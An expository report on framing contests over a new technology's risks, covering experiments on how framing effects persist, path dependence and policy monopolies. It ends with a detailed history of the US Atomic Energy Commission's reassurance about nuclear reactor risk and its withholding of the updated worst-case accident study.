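# Who first defines a new technology's risks, and what follows

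## Frames, framing contests and what it means to speak first

The first widely heard account of a new technology's dangers may come from its makers, the government that funds it, scientists or critics. The source matters if that account later affects how governments regulate the technology, how much people trust its developers and which risks get attention. Makers of civilian drones said little in public about privacy while their products spread. By contrast, the chief executives of the leading AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The two industries also differ in their customers, accidents and regulators, so this comparison alone cannot show what either approach achieved.

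### What a frame contains

To frame a situation is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, which means easier to notice, understand and remember. Robert Entman proposed this definition in *Framing* (1993), where he tried to unify the scattered academic uses of the word. A speaker can do up to four things by framing: define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgment and suggest a remedy.

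Entman's example is the cold war frame, which dominated American coverage of foreign affairs until shortly before the article appeared. A reporter using it would present a civil war abroad as a problem, trace it to communist rebels, condemn the rebels for atheistic aggression and commend American support for the other side.

The scheme is easy to apply to machines. Suppose a drone with a camera hovers over a back garden. The householder complains about lost privacy, blames an operator who is free to film anyone, calls the filming wrong and wants a surveillance law. An airline pilot looking at the same drone worries about collisions, blames untrained flyers, calls them careless and wants compulsory registration. Both descriptions can be accurate. But a legislature would have to pass the surveillance law, while an aviation agency would handle registration, so choosing between the frames also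 helps choose the policy venue, the body that decides the issue.

To show how much a description can do on its own, Entman relies on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent of people. When the researchers described the same choice by the number who would die, only 22 percent chose the certain option.

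That is a large effect, but the conditions favored it. The disease was imaginary, and nobody offered the other wording. In a public argument somebody usually does, and the audience already has convictions. Entman allows that a committed civil libertarian might reject mandatory AIDS testing even when a pollster presents it purely as a matter of public health. The experiment shows that a frame can shift opinion, but it did not test whether the first frame keeps its influence after people hear a second.

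### Framing contests

Charlotte Ryan coined the term framing contest in 1991, in her writing on political activism, for a public struggle in which groups try to get their own frame adopted. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, recounts the moves Ryan described. They include attacks, such as discrediting an opponent through extreme cases, and defences, such as declining to restate the opponent's claim. *Framing and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) adds two terms from research on protest. Counterframing is when opponents try to rebut or neutralise a group's account, and reframing is when the group replies to limit the damage.

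A framing contest may end without a winner. In a model by the management scholar Sarah Kaplan, which Anthis and colleagues summarise, people first propose frames, then dispute one another's legitimacy and seek allies. Finally, they either agree on a common frame or remain divided and postpone the decision. Kaplan built the model for a single organisation, and other researchers have since extended similar ideas to whole industries, including biofuels and pay television. Postponement matters in regulation because a company already selling its product may be content with a stalemate.

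Explaining who wins a framing contest is harder than describing what the contestants do. Benford and Snow complain that studies of these contests tend to offer a tautology, in which the winners had the most resonant frame and the proof of its resonance is that they won. Claims about speaking first can be circular in the same way. An analyst who starts from a settled outcome and calls the account that stuck the first one will always find that first accounts stick. To avoid this, analysts have to establish when each account appeared before they consider which one stuck.

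Some factors in a frame's success can be assessed in advance. Benford and Snow list the speaker's standing, how well the account fits visible events, and whether a group's actions match its words. Nuclear disarmament campaigners invited former members of the defence establishment, including Daniel Ellsberg, to speak on their platforms to gain the authority of insiders. A developer who warns about its own product already has that authority, but it also has a consistency problem because it continues to build the product.

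The evidence that early framing changes outcomes is thin and mixed. In a 1993 study cited by Benford and Snow, Walsh and colleagues concluded that in disputes over waste incinerators, protesters' early choice of a broad appeal, such as recycling rather than "not in my back yard", may have mattered more than a community's wealth or degree of organisation. In a 1996 study of the American civil rights movement, Valocchi instead attributed the success of its "rights" frame to who controlled funding, who had access to political elites and whom those elites repressed. If this pattern is common, a frame may last because its backers are powerful, regardless of who spoke first. Both studies also concern activists, and most protest groups lack the money and access of a company with a product to sell.

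### First to whom, where and about what

Who speaks first about a technology's risks depends on the audience and the country. *The Invisible Future* counts Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, which called for "watchfulness, and if necessary quick action", among the earliest expressions of doubt about nuclear technology, but Einstein was writing to a president, not to the public. Similarly, a company may be first to describe its product's risks at home and then find, on entering a foreign market, that critics there have already described them.

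Who counts as first also depends on which risk is meant. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, points out that labels such as "genetically modified organisms", "nanotechnology" and "artificial intelligence" each cover many activities with quite different dangers. Someone can be the first to warn of one of these dangers but late to warn of the others, or never mention them. Different people can even be first to identify different dangers of the same substances. In the early 1960s, Rachel Carson drew attention to organic chemicals that build up in the bodies of animals. Three decades later, Theo Colborn and colleagues showed that some of the same chemicals also disrupt hormones, at much lower concentrations.

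Other accounts reached hardly anyone. Scientists have known the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century, and according to the law review article, they had confirmed its likely importance two to three decades before it reached the policy agenda. Entman describes a similar case from before the Gulf War of 1991, when American politicians argued over whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was not part of that debate, so journalists did not treat it as news, the idea gained few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it.

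In this report, a first frame is the earliest account of a technology's risks to reach a wide public or the lawmakers in a given country. This definition excludes Einstein's letter and the early science of climate change. Its weakness is that it includes only accounts that have already had some success. Whatever helped an account reach a wide audience, whether money, fame or a friendly press, may also explain what happened afterwards.

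Anthis and colleagues observe that frames for an emerging technology are often not yet in place, so people borrow them from related technologies or from general ideas such as fairness. A developer that believes it is opening the discussion may in effect be speaking second, to people who already judge the new technology by the reputation of an older one.

### Five things a developer can do early

| Early strategy | Test |
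|---|---|
| Silence | The developer gives no public account of the risk, whatever selling or lobbying it does meanwhile. |
| Concealment | The developer has evidence of the risk and keeps it from people who could act on it. |
| Reassurance | The developer or its sponsor mentions the risk in order to call it small or under control. |
| Promotion | The developer advertises the benefits and leaves the risk out. |
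| Developer warning | The people building the technology say publicly that it is dangerous and needs safeguards. |

Concealment differs from silence in that the company knows about the risk, but outsiders can rarely tell what a company knew until a lawsuit or leak reveals its documents. A case that looks like silence for ten years may turn out to have been concealment. Promotion also overlaps with silence when an advertiser praises a product without mentioning its dangers. Promotion is still a useful separate label when the praise becomes the public's main idea of what the technology is.

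None of the tests depends on motive. A warning passes the test whether it is sincere or doubles as an advertisement for how powerful the product is. A developer can also use more than one strategy. It can reassure legislators in private about a risk that it never mentions to customers, or warn of one danger while promoting the product as the cure for another. The label therefore describes how a developer handles a particular risk with a particular audience, not the company as a whole.

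### Why the early years might matter: the Collingridge dilemma

An early account of a technology's risks carries more weight if governments have to act before the evidence is in. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued in 1980 that new technologies put governments in this position. While a technology is young, a government can still change its course easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify intervening. The harms show up through wide use, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). By then, factories, habits and whole industries have grown up around the technology, a process Collingridge called entrenchment.

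The dilemma gives early speakers an opportunity because, while a technology is still easy to control, officials have few accident records or long-term studies to consult. They must rely on somebody's description of what might go wrong, and the developer usually knows the most. A description can also help bring about what it predicts. Genus and Stirling recount what Collingridge called the hedging circle, in which energy planners assume generous growth in demand, just in case, and build power stations to match. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and demand rises, so the forecast looks correct. That example concerns energy demand, but an official forecast of safety could work in a similar way if it led a government to stop funding research that might contradict it.

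Those who speak first about a technology's risks also know little about them, so their account has a good chance of being wrong. In the 1930s the leading scientific authority on lead in the environment was a researcher named Kehoe, whose findings came to set the accepted, but mistaken, threshold for safe exposure. Genus and Stirling present the episode as a case of a few experts dominating a field, which suggests that an early reassurance may last because nobody has the standing to dispute it. Political pressure may also favour reassurance. *Social Control of Technological Risks* discusses work on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that officials face political pressure to adopt the optimistic estimate when the safe catch is uncertain.

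Collingridge's argument is easy to overstate. According to the law review article, regulators can often foresee the harm a new machine will do, because its fuel use and exhaust obey known physics and chemistry. Harm is much harder to foresee when scientists have only just discovered how it comes about, or when it depends on how people behave, as with smartphones and social media. It would follow that the first speaker has the most room to define a danger when it lies in people's behaviour, and rather little when an engineer can measure it.

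A technology can become entrenched regardless of how its risks were first framed. Once people have bought it and investors have paid for it, it can become too expensive to change, whether its makers warned, reassured or said nothing. The dilemma explains why early decisions are hard to undo, but not whether early framing much influenced those decisions.

### The claim in four premises

The idea that the first account of a technology's risks changes what comes later is really a chain of four claims.

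1. Journalists, lawmakers or a large part of the public take up the first account.
2. The account survives the arrival of rival accounts.
3. It shapes who regulates the technology and how.
4. The outcome would have differed had someone else spoken first.

The whole claim is less likely to be true than any one of its premises. If, purely for illustration, each premise had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole claim would have about a 24 percent chance. Accounts of the power of speaking first tend to focus on uptake, which is the easiest part to document. A historian can count newspaper articles or look for a developer's phrases in the record of a parliamentary debate. Survival takes longer to establish, because a framing has to face serious opposition before anyone can tell whether it is durable or merely unchallenged. Matching language is not enough to show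 influence on regulation, since officials may borrow a company's vocabulary to justify a rule they would have written anyway.

The counterfactual is the hardest claim to support because nobody can observe the same technology's history with a different first speaker. The closest substitute is to compare countries where different people spoke first about the same technology, or different technologies under the same national institutions. Other factors could explain the differences, however. An accident may have changed the debate, or only one country may have had an industry to protect. Expected regulation may also influence who speaks first. A developer that expects strict rules has a reason to speak early and influence them, while one that expects to be left alone has less reason to say anything. Developers' strategies would then correlate with later regulation without having caused it.

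### Regulation, trust and attention

The effects of being first to define a technology's risks, if there are any, could appear in regulation, trust and attention. Regulation covers which body has authority over the technology, what its rules require and how soon they arrive. Trust is the public's willingness to believe developers and regulators. It differs from approval of the technology, since people may use a product every day and still not believe the company that makes it. Attention is the share of public and official concern that each risk receives.

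A single early account of a technology's risks could affect regulation, trust and attention in different ways. A developer's warning might bring regulation forward but also make people trust the developer less, if they conclude that it is building something it considers dangerous. Reassurance might win trust for years and then lose all of it in a week after a trigger event, such as an accident, leak or scandal that suddenly draws attention to a risk. A prominent warning about one risk could also reduce concern about others, an effect called displacement, or it could raise interest in all of them. A researcher who tracks only the risk in the warning cannot tell which has happened.

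## How an early account of risk could last

An early account of a technology's risks can last because people keep believing it, or because laws and agencies keep reflecting it after most people have forgotten it. Researchers can test whether beliefs last through experiments, which usually follow participants for a few days or weeks. Institutions change over years or decades, so the evidence about them comes mainly from history and from models in economics and political science.

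### How quickly a single message fades

Most framing experiments measure opinion once, right after participants read something. In a widely cited 1997 experiment, Nelson and colleagues gave people different versions of a local news story about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally. Readers of a version about free speech were more tolerant of the Klan than readers of a version about public disorder. These are emphasis frames, which stress different considerations about the same subject, as Lecheler and de Vreese (2019) explain in their textbook *News Framing Effects*. Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem used equivalency frames, which word logically identical options differently. Rival accounts of a technology's risks nearly always differ in emphasis, so the large shift in responses to the disease problem is a poor guide to how much those accounts would change opinion.

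Researchers who question the same participants again later have found conflicting results on how long an effect lasts. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson (2003) gave people articles about campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the power of special interests. The articles shifted opinion, but the effect was gone ten days later. De Vreese (2004) reported that an effect had faded after two weeks, even though participants had heard almost nothing from politicians on the subject in between. Tewksbury and colleagues (2000), however, found a weaker but still significant effect after three weeks. In *What a Difference a Day Makes?*, Lecheler and de Vreese (2011) review these conflicting results and add an earlier experiment of their own, in which a single news frame still had a visible effect after two weeks.

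*How long do news framing effects last?* (2016), a systematic review of these studies, concluded that most of them found some effect beyond the first exposure. But researchers rarely explain why they waited ten days rather than thirty. According to Lecheler and de Vreese's textbook, nobody had tested for a permanent effect on opinion by 2019.

Part of the conflict may come from differences in what participants already know. Baden and Lecheler proposed in 2012 that whether a frame leaves no trace, fades or persists depends on the reader's existing knowledge. In their model, a frame is most likely to persist when it is new to the reader but the reader knows enough to make sense of it. Experiments fit this model, since people with moderate political knowledge tend to show the longest-lasting effects. Frames for a new technology are usually new to readers, but readers may not know enough to understand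 them. Someone who has never heard of carbon nanotubes has little to connect a warning about them to, and may forget it within days.

In a 2009 study of technology adoption, Vishwanath found that negative frames had stronger and longer-lasting effects than positive ones. If that is true of risk in general, a warning should outlast an equally prominent reassurance. Effects also seem to last longer on subjects that are rarely in the news, probably because participants see less about them between tests. The risks of a new technology often get little coverage, at least until something goes wrong.

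### Repetition and reply

A company or ministry can repeat its account many times. The political scientist John Zaller argued in the 1990s that the media cause large, lasting changes in public opinion only when they present the same view again and again. He expected the effects to cancel out when people hear two sides.

In a study with 1,324 participants, Lecheler and de Vreese measured opinion immediately after people saw a frame and at four later points. In between, they gave some participants the same frame again and others a competing one. Seeing the same frame twice did not systematically strengthen its effect, although it could when the second exposure came soon after the first. A later experiment by Lecheler, Keer and colleagues (2015) spread four sessions over 42 days. Such studies suggest that repetition makes an effect last longer without making it much larger. A company that repeats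 a reassurance may therefore keep the support of people it has already persuaded but persuade few others.

Competing frames did more to weaken an early account. In the experiment with 1,324 participants, the latest frame had the strongest influence on opinion, which psychologists call a recency effect. The opposite is a primacy effect, in which the first frame counts most. The competing frame had no significant advantage when it arrived within about a day of the first. An early account is therefore most vulnerable to a rival account that arrives after the audience has begun to forget the first.

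Dennis Chong and James Druckman found a similar result in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), which reports two experiments, one on the Patriot Act, the American anti-terrorism law of 2001. Competing messages cancelled each other out when people received them together. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

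Participants who judged the information deliberately as they received it were an important exception. Their opinions were more stable, and they gave more weight to what they had heard earlier. Chong and Druckman, in *Counter-Framing Effects*, found that people motivated to form strong opinions from an initial frame also tended, under some conditions, to defend those opinions against later counter-frames. Certainty also seems to help an early frame's effect last. In an experiment by Matthes and Schemer (2012), with two exposures ten days apart, a competing frame was less likely to cancel the original effect among people who felt sure of their opinion.

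So the first account has an advantage mainly among people who think hard about it when they hear it. Few people do so while a technology is obscure, but those few may include the officials, campaigners and specialist journalists who later shape its regulation. These experiments tested citizens, so they can't show whether officials respond the same way.

An early frame could also last by influencing what people read next, even if they forgot the original article. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) held four sessions over 21 days, and the participants who were allowed to pick their own articles repeatedly chose ones that agreed with the attitude they already had. But in Druckman and Nelson's experiment, the frames lost their influence among participants who discussed the subject with people who had read the other article.

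### Experiments on new technologies

Most adults already have some view on elections and anti-terrorism laws. For *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies* (2011), James Druckman and Toby Bolsen chose two newer subjects, genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes (microscopic cylinders of carbon used in electronics and materials). They varied the arguments that participants received and whether those arguments came with facts, and they measured opinion over time.

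Adding facts to an argument made it barely more persuasive. Once participants had formed a clear opinion, they interpreted new facts in its favour, a habit known as motivated reasoning. This finding is the most direct experimental support for the idea that the first account of a technology's risks has an advantage. The advantage need not depend on memory, because a person may forget the first message but keep the opinion it produced, and interpret later evidence to fit. However, the first message must produce a clear opinion to have this effect, and many messages do not.

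An experiment on nanotechnology shows that news articles can have only a weak immediate effect on how people judge risk. *How news stories can influence perceptions of emerging technologies* (Shipman, 2015) reports that Andrew Binder and colleagues divided 250 college students into four groups. One group read an article that quoted scientists in open conflict. Another read an article about the same kind of disagreement that kept each scientist's caveats, a third read an article without quotations, and a control group read nothing. In most comparisons, the articles made no significant difference to how risky students thought nanotechnology was.

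Among students who were highly deferential to scientific authority, however, those who read about open conflict thought the technology significantly riskier than those who read the version with caveats. Those in the other two groups fell about halfway between. But reading about conflict did not make students any more certain of their views. Given what Matthes and Schemer found about certainty, these opinions would be easy for a later message to change.

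### A calculation of fading opinion

Suppose a televised warning raises support for a new safety law by 12 percentage points, and that this increase halves every two weeks. It would be 6 points after two weeks, 3 after four, 1.5 after six and 0.75 after eight. An ordinary opinion poll could not distinguish 0.75 points from zero.

The calculation assumes a constant rate of decay, no reminders and no reply from anyone else. It also treats the public as uniform, although the experiments suggest that a minority may keep an early opinion while everyone else gradually reverts. The two-week half-life is only an assumption, and the effect faded faster than that in Druckman and Nelson's experiment.

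Reminders would change the result most. If a fresh warning every two weeks restored the shift to 12 points, support would stay between 6 and 12 points above its starting level for as long as the campaign continued. This favours whoever can afford to keep repeating the warning, whether or not they spoke first. Researchers studying real technologies could easily mistake the effect of a large publicity budget for the effect of an early start.

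### Path dependence

Institutions can preserve an early decision without anyone repeating the argument for it. The best-known account of how this happens is the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Arthur considered two technologies that each become more attractive as more people adopt them. If a few early customers happen to choose the same one, it improves, the next customers have more reason to choose it, and it may take the whole market even if the other would have been better in the long run. This is an example of path dependence, in which early steps make later steps in the same direction more likely.

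Arthur attributed these increasing returns to high set-up costs, learning through use, the benefits of doing what others do, and expectations about which option will prevail. Each has a counterpart in regulation. A government that treats drones as a problem of air safety has to write technical standards and hire people who understand aircraft, and those people get better at the job. Manufacturers design products to meet the standards, and other countries may copy them. Investors then plan on air safety rules remaining the main constraint. A later government that cares more about privacy can still act, but it has to build a second body of expertise from very little.

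Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that politics is even more prone to lock-in than markets. Groups that win an early contest can use public authority to change the rules in their own favour. Legislators and drafters of constitutions often deliberately make laws hard to repeal. Politicians rarely look beyond the next election, so they have little reason to accept the immediate drawbacks of a reform whose benefits will take fifteen years to arrive. A firm with a bad product may lose customers to a competitor, but an agency that misjudges a risk usually has no competitor, and its mistakes are hard to trace.

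The Pólya urn, a simple probability model that both Arthur and Pierson used, shows how much an early event can matter. The urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The proportion of red balls eventually settles, but before the first draw every final proportion is equally likely.

If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one white. The probability that the final proportion of red is below *x* is now *x*². Red therefore has a (1/2)², or 1 in 4, chance of ending below one half and a 3 in 4 chance of ending with the majority.

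The second draw can erase this advantage. Another red ball raises red's chance of a final majority to 7 in 8, but a white ball leaves the urn with two of each colour and no advantage for red. The first draw also matters less when the urn starts with more balls. If it begins with ten of each colour, a red first draw gives red only about a 59 percent chance of a final majority. This is closer to the position of a developer whose audience already has strong views from an older technology.

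The urn model leaves out arguments and people who might change their minds. It assumes that every draw counts equally, that nobody removes balls, and that nothing outside the urn affects it. Real politics breaks all of these assumptions, most obviously when there is an accident. Suppose the urn has grown to 20 red balls and 10 white, giving red about a 97 percent chance of keeping its majority. If somebody then adds 30 white balls, red's chance falls below 1 percent. A trigger event could likewise undo a long early lead if it is large compared with everything that has built up before it.

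Lock-in also does not necessarily preserve a mistake. The standard example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1985 as an early design that survived because typists had learned it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence that a better keyboard existed was weak. Similarly, an early description of a danger may last because it has become too hard for officials to abandon or because it was roughly right, and its survival alone does not show which.

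### Policy venues and monopolies

Path dependence explains why early choices persist, but not why a particular description of a risk would persist with them. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained this in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) by studying how the accepted description of an issue, which they called its policy image, interacts with its policy venue.

Institutions differ in what they can notice and do. A court hears claims from injured people, an agriculture ministry tends to ask about harvests, and a health agency counts the sick. Once an institution has authority over a technology, it collects the data and consults the experts that suit its task. Dangers outside that task may go unrecorded, and the original description of the problem then looks complete to the officials who rely on it.

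A policy monopoly arises when a small group of officials, legislators and firms controls both where an issue is decided and the accepted description of it. As long as most people think of the issue as technical and beneficial, outsiders have little reason to demand a say, and without outsiders the group has little reason to question that description. American nuclear power in its early decades is the standard example.

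Baumgartner and Jones also discussed a change of venue in pesticide regulation. From 1947 the US Department of Agriculture, whose main task was to help farmers, registered pesticides under federal law. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) presented the same chemicals as a threat to wildlife and human health, but the department kept its authority for another eight years. The new Environmental Protection Agency took over in 1970 and banned most uses of the insecticide DDT in 1972. The rules had continued to reflect the view of pesticides as a farming tool for years after Carson's very successful attack on it, until the change of venue helped end that arrangement quickly.

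Groups that lose in one venue often look for another, a tactic called venue shopping. In the United States they can try the courts, the states, a different congressional committee or a different agency. This makes a policy monopoly easier to attack there than in a country where one ministry decides everything. Baumgartner and Jones found that policy often stays stable for decades and then changes fast, when new attention and a new venue reinforce each other. A policy monopoly can therefore protect an early account of risk for a long time, but not necessarily permanently.

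### When a short-lived opinion becomes a long-lived rule

A warning can have a lasting effect on policy even if its effect on opinion fades, as it does in laboratory experiments, because a government can pass a lasting law before opinion shifts back. In the illustration above, support for a safety law was still 6 points higher two weeks after the warning. If that is enough to produce a majority and the legislature votes that week, the law is in place before support falls back. By the eighth week the warning has almost no effect on opinion, but repeal would need a new majority, and the agency in charge has started to hire.

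All of this depends on when the legislature votes. If it votes in the eighth week instead, most of the public support from the warning will have faded. Many new technologies face no early vote, and their makers sell them under existing laws. In those cases, no new rule would preserve an early account of the risks, although a company might still benefit from the delay.

The early account must also have influenced the law. Records of how legislators chose between competing agencies or drafts are better evidence of that influence than the law's date or wording. Opinion polls can help show whether the account lasted because people still believed it or because the rules still reflected it. If the public has turned against the account but the agency still applies it, it survived because of the institution. If the rules change soon after public opinion does, the account probably depended on public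 belief.

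## Reassurance by the promoter: nuclear power

From 1954 until Congress broke it up in 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and decide whether each plant was safe. The National Institutes of Health later had a similar dual role in genetic engineering. People can discount a company's claim that its own product is safe, but the same claim from a regulator sounds like an official finding, even if the regulator also needs the product to succeed. For more than a decade, few people outside the nuclear establishment knew enough to contradict the Commission, so its history shows how long a promoter's reassurance can last and what can end it.

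### A technology people already feared

Most people first heard of nuclear energy when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Physicists who had helped build the bomb then campaigned for international control, warning that other countries would soon have their own. Anyone who wanted to sell electricity from reactors had to address people who associated nuclear energy with mass death.

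Early promoters of nuclear power made use of its association with the bomb. The physicist Alvin Weinberg told a Senate committee in December 1945 that atomic power could "cure as well as kill". In his "Atoms for Peace" address to the United Nations in 1953, President Eisenhower described the horror of nuclear war and then said the same force could become "a great boon". In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) attribute the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 mostly to the cold war. Forecasts of energy demand gave no urgent reason to build reactors, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would build a civilian industry first.

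People therefore first understood nuclear energy as a whole in terms of the bomb. But lawmakers first heard about the risk of an accident at a commercial power plant from the Commission and its industrial partners. They usually said that a disaster was possible but very unlikely, and that engineers would solve the remaining problems. Neither claimed that plants were perfectly safe, and Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress in 1954 that accidents could happen however careful everyone was.

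The most famous statement of the period was more extravagant, and it was promotion rather than reassurance. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, told science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". Defenders later argued that he meant fusion, a separate programme that was still secret. In *Too Cheap to Meter*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian Thomas Wellock finds no support for this in Strauss's papers and notes that Strauss repeated the prediction days later when reporters asked about ordinary reactors. But Strauss had said he was speaking for himself, and the power industry disowned the phrase. The president of one Cleveland utility called it "a myth", because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill.

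### Promoting and licensing the same reactor

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission to continue making weapons, encourage a nuclear industry and protect the public from its hazards. Willard Libby, one of the five commissioners, worried in 1955 that the new technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

An application from a group of utilities soon showed how these duties could conflict. In January 1956 the group asked to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced and little-tested design, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Commission's panel of outside safety experts concluded that there was not yet enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. Strauss told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking, although the Commission had not yet decided whether to allow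 construction. In August the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional permit. They refused to give the panel's report to the governor of Michigan.

Walker and Wellock wrote as staff historians of the agency that inherited the Commission's regulatory work, and they judge that work fairly mildly. They think officials took safety seriously but more readily assumed that someone would solve a safety problem than that anyone would build a reactor.

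### The worst case and the liability cap

Companies also doubted that the risk was small enough to ignore. Private insurers offered $60 million of cover per reactor, far more than any other American industry could get, but executives thought a serious accident would cost more. McCune said General Electric would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless Congress provided further protection.

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which controlled nearly all nuclear legislation, asked for an estimate of the worst damage a reactor accident could do. Brookhaven National Laboratory supplied one in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), usually called WASH-740. The analysts imagined a reactor that lost its cooling water, followed by the failure of both the emergency cooling and the containment building,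 the heavy structure meant to keep radioactive material in. They estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

The Commission presented these figures with the reassurance that such an accident was unlikely. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), it polled experts, whose answers suggested about one such accident per million years of operating a reactor. It also admitted that nobody would ever know the exact probability.

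The Price-Anderson Act followed in August 1957. It added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million available from private insurers. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million limit rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a "blank check". The total was 8 percent of the worst-case damage, although Congress could vote to pay more. The Act was intended mainly to promote nuclear power, but Anderson, who was angry about the Detroit permit, also used it to make the safety panel's reports public and require a public hearing on every reactor. The hearings gave future opponents of nuclear power a place to be heard. The Commission disliked both reforms but accepted them to get the insurance.

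### The update that the Commission withheld

In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for a new version of WASH-740 to support an extension of the insurance scheme. The Commission probably hoped for lower damage estimates, but reactors had grown and now contained more radioactive material. In *Containing the Atom*, Walker (1992) reports from internal records that Brookhaven's analysts projected $17 billion in damage and contamination over an area that could be as large as Pennsylvania.

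Officials also hired a consultancy to estimate the probability of a disaster. From about 1,500 reactor-years of experience without one, the consultancy could say with 95 percent confidence only that the chance was no higher than one in 500 per reactor-year. At that rate, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a disaster, so a higher rate was unlikely. The true rate could have been much lower, but the record was too short to show it.

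This limit and the experts' earlier guess imply very different risks. A fleet of 100 reactors running for 40 years accumulates 4,000 reactor-years. At one disaster per million reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time is about 0.4 percent, while at one per 500, the expected number is eight. A second estimate, which combined failure data with expert judgment, produced probabilities so small that the Commission's own regulatory staff considered them useless. The reassurance rested on judgment, though it might have been right.

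The Commission needed an alarming estimate to justify the insurance, but it feared that the coal lobby and local opponents would quote the same estimate against new plants. One commissioner, John Palfrey, told colleagues that they were treating the risk as small enough to impose on city populations but too large for manufacturers to bear, and urged them to publish. Industry representatives urged them not to. In June 1965 Glenn Seaborg, by then chairman, warned the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that damage could be "substantially more" than the 1957 figure, but did not say how much more. Another commissioner persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention the study.

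This was reassurance combined with concealment, because lawmakers learned that the worst case had become worse and the public did not. Walker thinks scientists lost little through the secrecy, since the update contained no important new insight into reactor safety. But critics lacked a worst-case figure they could cite, and the drafts stayed unpublished until 1973. Accounts of that figure still differ. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives 45,000 deaths for the update, whereas Walker found that Brookhaven had decided not to estimate casualties.

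For a while the public seemed content. In a 1965 poll, 60.5 percent of people in Buchanan, New York, which had a working reactor, viewed nuclear power favourably and 3 percent unfavourably. In Atlanta, which had neither a reactor nor a publicity campaign, the figures were 45.3 and 7.7 percent. The industry concluded that people became more confident in nuclear power as they grew familiar with it, although people in Buchanan may have had other reasons to like their plant. More than a third of respondents in Buchanan and nearly half in Atlanta expressed neither view. Much of the apparent consensus was therefore a lack of opposition, which a later message could change.

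### How the Commission lost its authority

Opposition to nuclear power began with concern about fallout from weapons tests. Scientists argued publicly about fallout in the late 1950s, and people who had never thought about radiation began to worry about small doses. Local campaigns then helped to stop proposed reactors in New York City and at Bodega Bay, near California's San Andreas fault. The Atomic Energy Commission responded with films, booklets and milder terms, such as "design basis accident" instead of "maximum credible accident".

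The Atomic Energy Commission's legal authority also limited what it could say. Power stations release warm water that can harm fish, and nuclear plants released more than coal plants. When critics objected, the Commission replied that the law let it regulate only radiation, and the courts agreed. Environmentalists took this as indifference, and Walker and Wellock say the dispute turned many of them from ambivalent to opposed.

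In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at a weapons laboratory funded by the Commission, argued that the Commission's radiation limits were far too loose. They calculated that if everyone in the country received the permitted dose, there would be 17,000 extra cancers a year, and later raised the estimate to 32,000. Most radiation specialists disagreed, partly because the whole population could not receive the dose allowed at a plant's fence. But Gofman and Tamplin's claims had unusual credibility because they were insiders. In 1971 the Commission proposed cutting permitted releases by a factor of about 100. It hoped to reassure the public, but many critics doubted that it would enforce the new limits.

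The most damaging dispute concerned emergency cooling. By 1967 the Commission's advisers had accepted that molten fuel from a large reactor might break through the containment building, so safety depended on getting water to the fuel in time. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the break that had caused the leak. The test apparatus differed greatly from a real reactor, and the result was far from conclusive. The Commission nevertheless tried to keep the result from the public and even from the Joint Committee while it hurried out interim rules.

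News of the tests got out anyway, and the Commission agreed to public hearings. These began in early 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule changed only a few details. The testimony had a greater effect, because the Commission's own experts disagreed about whether the interim rules were good enough, and until then the public had mostly heard a single official judgment.

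In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, giving licensing and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to another agency. This was partly a response to critics, who had long said that letting one agency both promote and regulate nuclear power was like having a fox guard a henhouse. It was also partly a response to President Nixon, who had asked after the Arab oil embargo for a separate agency that could license plants faster.

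### When the coverage and the committees changed

William Gamson and Andre Modigliani studied four decades of this argument in *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989). They examined television news, newsmagazines, cartoons and opinion columns from times when events put nuclear power in the news, and sorted the material into "packages", or frames with their stock images and slogans. A package about progress had little competition in the early decades. The national media paid little attention in 1966 when fuel partly melted at the breeder reactor near Detroit that the safety panel had doubted ten years earlier.

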